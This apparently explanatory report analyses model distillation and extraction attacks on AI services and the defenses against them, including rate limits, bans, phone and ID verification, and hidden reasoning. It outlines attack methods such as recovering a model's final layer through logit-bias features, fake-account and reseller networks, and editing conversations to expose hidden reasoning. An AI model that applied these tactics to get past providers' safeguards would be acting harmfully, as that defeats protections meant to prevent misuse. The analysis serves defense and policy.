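A company can publish the existence and purpose of a safeguard without revealing each time it acts. Publishing this information weakens security only slightly, since a determined rival could discover a substantial restriction for less than $1,000. It also lets customers choose another product and lets critics object, as they did here. Anthropic published it, but in a place where few customers would look. Revealing every decision weakens security more, because an automated search uses that feedback.

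*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes two intermediate options suggested by Fable 5: independent audits of what the hidden measure targeted, and notices for verified, legitimate users. Audits could catch a safeguard that had been expanded without disclosure, but they would not tell customers which answers to distrust. Notices for verified users would solve that problem for large companies and universities, but probably not for a student working alone.

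A company could also delay its notices. If customers received a weekly list of the answers that a safeguard had weakened, they could ask for refunds, appeal mistakes and remove those answers from a benchmark. An attacker whose search needed 100 rounds, each building on the last, would need almost two years to finish. But an engineer who relied on a weakened answer might deploy faulty code before the notice arrived.

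## Copying models through thousands of accounts

Someone copying a model can use nearly every ordinary answer, so it matters little to them whether a notice arrives immediately or a week late. Because copying requires so many answers, rate limits should work better against it than against any other attack.

Some kinds of model extraction recover a model's internal numbers exactly. The kind that matters most for chatbots is distillation, which trains a "student" model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling somebody else's model without permission is disputed.

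### From small models to one layer of a large one

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on Amazon and BigML services that trained small models on customers' data and then answered queries. The researchers copied models they had set up themselves as stand-ins for a victim's, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The quickest copy took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the slowest took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes.

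The services made copying easy by returning a confidence value with each label. For the simplest models, each confidence value gives one equation in the model's unknown parameters, so a model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns and takes about 101 queries to copy. Without confidence values, copying some models took up to 100 times as many queries. One of the methods that used only labels extended Lowd and Meek's search for messages that pass a spam filter.

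The slowest attack took 4,013 queries, so a cap of 100 a day would have stretched it to 41 days on one account. The same cap would have made a bank with 4,000 loan applications to score wait about as long. Price was no obstacle, since Google then let model owners charge as little as 50 cents per thousand queries, or about $2 for the whole attack.

Large language models have far too many parameters to copy this way, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The scores therefore contain much less independent information than their number suggests, and an attacker who collects enough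 of them can work out the layer. The researchers knew of no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and no obvious way to recover earlier layers.

Their attack relied on an interface feature that let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and it cost a tenth as much if the service also showed token probabilities. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such restrictions also affect honest developers, some of whom use the same feature to keep a model's output within a required format. Providers can't prevent distillation by restricting an optional feature, because it needs only the model's answers, which are what customers pay for.

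### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

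The alleged numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. It adds that OpenAI has been drawing attention to such activity since early 2025 and that Google published its own report on distillation in 2026.

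The US government publicly backed the accusations that month. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. The agencies listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

Most of the public evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic competes with the companies it named and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It describes the network addresses, request metadata and other companies' observations behind its conclusions, but outsiders can't check this evidence without the underlying records. The agencies' advisory provides some independent support, but at least one of its claims can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late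 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 had been released by then, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a copier gained. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu (also called Z.ai), but reports that Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

### How Anthropic found the accounts

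A distillation query may look exactly like a customer's, so Anthropic looked for patterns across many accounts, as it does to catch people searching for jailbreaks. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Other signs were huge volumes of requests on a few valuable skills, such as coding, and thousands of slight variations of the same prompt. The three agencies recommend that companies also watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend that companies compare records, because a campaign may divide its traffic among several providers.

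Resellers make these patterns harder to see. They buy access to US models, often under false identities, and sell it to people who can't get it directly. Because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, an honest developer there may use the same reseller as someone distilling the model, so their traffic arrives mixed.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers. Because these requests came from real users, they lacked the repetitive wording of a typical copying campaign. Some contained passwords and other confidential material, and the customers did not know that an American company was receiving it. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought saved conversations from data vendors. Limiting SenseTime's own queries could not have prevented this, because someone else had already collected the answers.

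### What a limit on each account restricts

The September report gives enough detail to work out how hard some campaigns used each account.

| Campaign, as alleged by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million a day | about 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 |
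| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in ten days | about 6 |

A cap of 100 queries a day would not have affected the average Moonshot or Xiaomi account. Zhipu would have needed about 770 accounts instead of 273, and Alibaba about 30,000 at its peak. Because accounts differ from the average, a cap might have limited the busiest ones, but it would also have limited honest developers, whose software can easily send hundreds of queries a day.

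An operator can measure each account's activity but usually can't tell how many accounts one person controls. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A per-account limit therefore restricts a person only to the extent that getting more accounts is difficult.

Limits on password guessing don't have this weakness. The limit of 100 failed attempts in a row in NIST guideline SP 800-63B applies to the account under attack. Someone guessing a particular person's password from a thousand computers still gets 100 guesses in total. Opening new accounts doesn't help, because the password belongs to the victim's account. The attacker can instead try a few common passwords on each of many accounts, but then can't choose whose account they break into.

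Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit as a defense against their own attack, capping how many measurements anyone could collect from the same prompt. To stop attackers from using several accounts, the operator would have to keep a shared record of everyone's queries, which the researchers considered a significant privacy risk. Even with that record, the limit would not stop distillation, because someone copying a model doesn't need to repeat a prompt. Distillation targets the whole model, and a limit at that level would cap the combined queries of all its customers.

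### What bans cost a copier

If limits and bans mainly force a copier to get more accounts, their effect depends on what an account costs. A defender can estimate the copier's bill like this:

total = queries × price per query + (flags / flags allowed before a ban) × price per account

As with attacks on image classifiers, flags raise the copier's costs because the operator bans an account after enough of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a copier makes 100,000 queries at $0.001 each, for $100. The operator flags 20,000 of them and bans each account after 20 flags, so the copier goes through 1,000 accounts. At $2 each, the accounts cost $2,000, bringing the total to $2,100.

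Doubling the price of a query would add only $100 to the copier's total cost but would double every honest customer's bill. The total would rise to $4,100 if accounts cost twice as much, if the operator flagged twice as many of the copier's queries, or if it banned accounts after ten flags instead of 20.

The formula leaves out the rate limit because it makes no difference in this example. Each account lasts for about 100 queries before it is banned. A copier who wants to finish in ten days can send ten queries a day from each account, so only a cap below ten would require more accounts. If the operator flagged nothing and relied on a cap of 100 queries a day, the copier would need 100 accounts, costing $200. The cap does slow the copying, which helps if the operator uses the extra time to look for connections between accounts.

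As bans get stricter, they eventually hurt honest customers. Suppose each customer sends 1,000 harmless queries a month, the operator wrongly flags 0.1% of those queries at random, and each customer's flag count resets every month.

| Flags before a ban | Copier's total cost | Honest customers banned per million each month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,100 | almost none |
| 10 | $4,100 | fewer than one |
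| 5 | $8,100 | about 3,700 |
| 1 | $40,100 | about 632,000 |

Lowering the limit from 20 flags to 10 doubles the copier's cost and bans almost none of these customers, so an operator with a limit of 20 should probably lower it. Lowering it from 10 to 5 doubles the cost again but bans thousands of people. Customers who send far more queries than average would be affected first. One who sends 20,000 harmless queries a month would collect about 20 flags, enough to reach even the highest of these limits.

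### The price of a fake account

The $2 in the example is within the range of prices that researchers have found for phone verification. Many websites text a code to new customers to check that they have a real phone, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The data come from an index that covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

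| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). But when the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another over 90%. If both vendors charge the average price and the buyer also pays for failures, a working American number costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents from the second.

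Besides a code, most accounts for programming with an AI model require a means of payment, and Anthropic reports that resellers used fake or stolen credit cards. A usable account therefore probably costs more than the code alone. For the hypothetical copier who needs 1,000 accounts, the codes would add between $80 and $4,930, depending on the country.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. A service benefits from those rules only if it requires local numbers, since attackers will otherwise buy codes wherever they are cheapest. Average prices by app support this. Codes for WhatsApp and Telegram, which tie an account to a visible phone number, cost $1.02 and $0.89, while codes for Instagram and X cost $0.10.

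Governments can also act against the vendors. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling codes for Russian numbers that September but kept selling them for numbers from other countries. A law in one country probably does little while numbers from elsewhere are just as cheap.

### Asking customers who they are

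An identity check can raise the price of an account much more than text message verification can. If getting a false identity past the check cost $20, each account in the example would cost $22 instead of $2, and the copier's total would rise from $2,100 to $22,100.

The main drawback of this for honest customers is a loss of privacy. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* points out that checks based on official ID or biometrics are more reliable but give the platform a lot of sensitive personal information. A chatbot's operator may then be able to link a person's passport to their questions about an illness, a divorce or a government they fear. Some people will decide not to ask, and others don't have an accepted document.

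Checking identity only on suspicious accounts exposes far fewer people's documents. Anthropic may require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't provide proof. In the example, an operator that asked for ID after five flags, instead of banning the account, would ask about 3,700 honest customers per million each month, whereas checking everyone at sign-up would mean collecting a million people's documents. The 3,700 would also keep their accounts if they were willing and able to show ID.

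Verified-access programs give vetted people capabilities that others don't get. Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably tell whether somebody studying a toxin wants a medicine or a weapon. A university laboratory has an institution to vouch for it, but an independent researcher or a three-person company may have no affiliation that a reviewer would recognize. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited those routes. Students and small companies therefore faced more scrutiny too.

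Neither kind of check stops someone who steals an account that has already passed. According to Anthropic, resellers use login details and API keys (the passwords that let software use a model) stolen from real customers. A stolen account is worth more when new accounts are harder to open, and the provider may bill or ban its owner instead of the thief.

### Making the answers less useful

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure covers the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. Attackers who collect only final answers may have lost much less.

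*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026), the fullest account of the new defenses, explains why Anthropic concentrated on reasoning. In the company's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Showing summaries instead of full reasoning therefore makes Claude's output less useful to a copier, though 71.8% is still a good score. Without the student's score before training, it is hard to tell how much it learned from either version.

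Hiding the reasoning made it a target for attackers. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to extract it. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Jailbreakers also search for reusable methods this way, and 12,000 queries is a small number for an attacker who plans to send millions.

Anthropic responded partly by restricting new accounts. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that API accounts created since August 31, 2026, cannot change earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed. Copiers had used such changes to expose that reasoning. The company started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. Some honest developers have to rewrite their software or let the model lose its earlier reasoning, which can increase their bills. Exempting older accounts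 spared most existing customers this work but gave copiers a reason to buy or steal old accounts. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic applied the rule to everyone.

On several recent models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can have Claude read that reasoning again. A ban can therefore harm the copier beyond the price of a replacement account, because reasoning they collected but had not yet decoded becomes much harder to use. The simple formula omits this loss.

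Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack, and it sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. A cap that depends on behavior restricts honest customers less than a low cap for everyone. Xu reports that since September 24 the company has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. In the invented example, charging for the 20,000 flagged queries brings in only $20 of the $2,100. If each query cost ten cents, as one with a long document might, it would bring in $2,000, as much as the accounts cost. Honest customers also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

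Distillers are paying customers, so a company that blocks them loses money. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up meaningful revenue. It also warns that distillers will move to less protected models if other developers don't block them too. For example, according to its September report, Zhipu switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model after Claude Fable's safeguards frustrated its attempts to collect answers about hacking.

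### Models that anyone can download

None of these limits applies to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Anyone can download it and query it as often as their computer allows. They have no account to lose and nobody counts flags, so the second half of the cost formula disappears and the price per query becomes the cost of running the computer. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so no rate limit could have prevented its use.

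Offline access also lets an attacker practice without being seen. Carlini and colleagues tested their method on six open models, including versions of LLaMA and Pythia, where they could compare the layer they recovered with the real one. Such access is just as useful to people who want to make models safer, because an auditor can send an open model a million test questions without asking permission, paying for access or setting off a safeguard against model theft.

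An attacker who copies a model can also publish the copy. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that releasing it openly would spread its capabilities beyond any government's control. Anyone who downloads the copy can use what it learned without facing the original developer's limits, which the attacker had to get past to build it.
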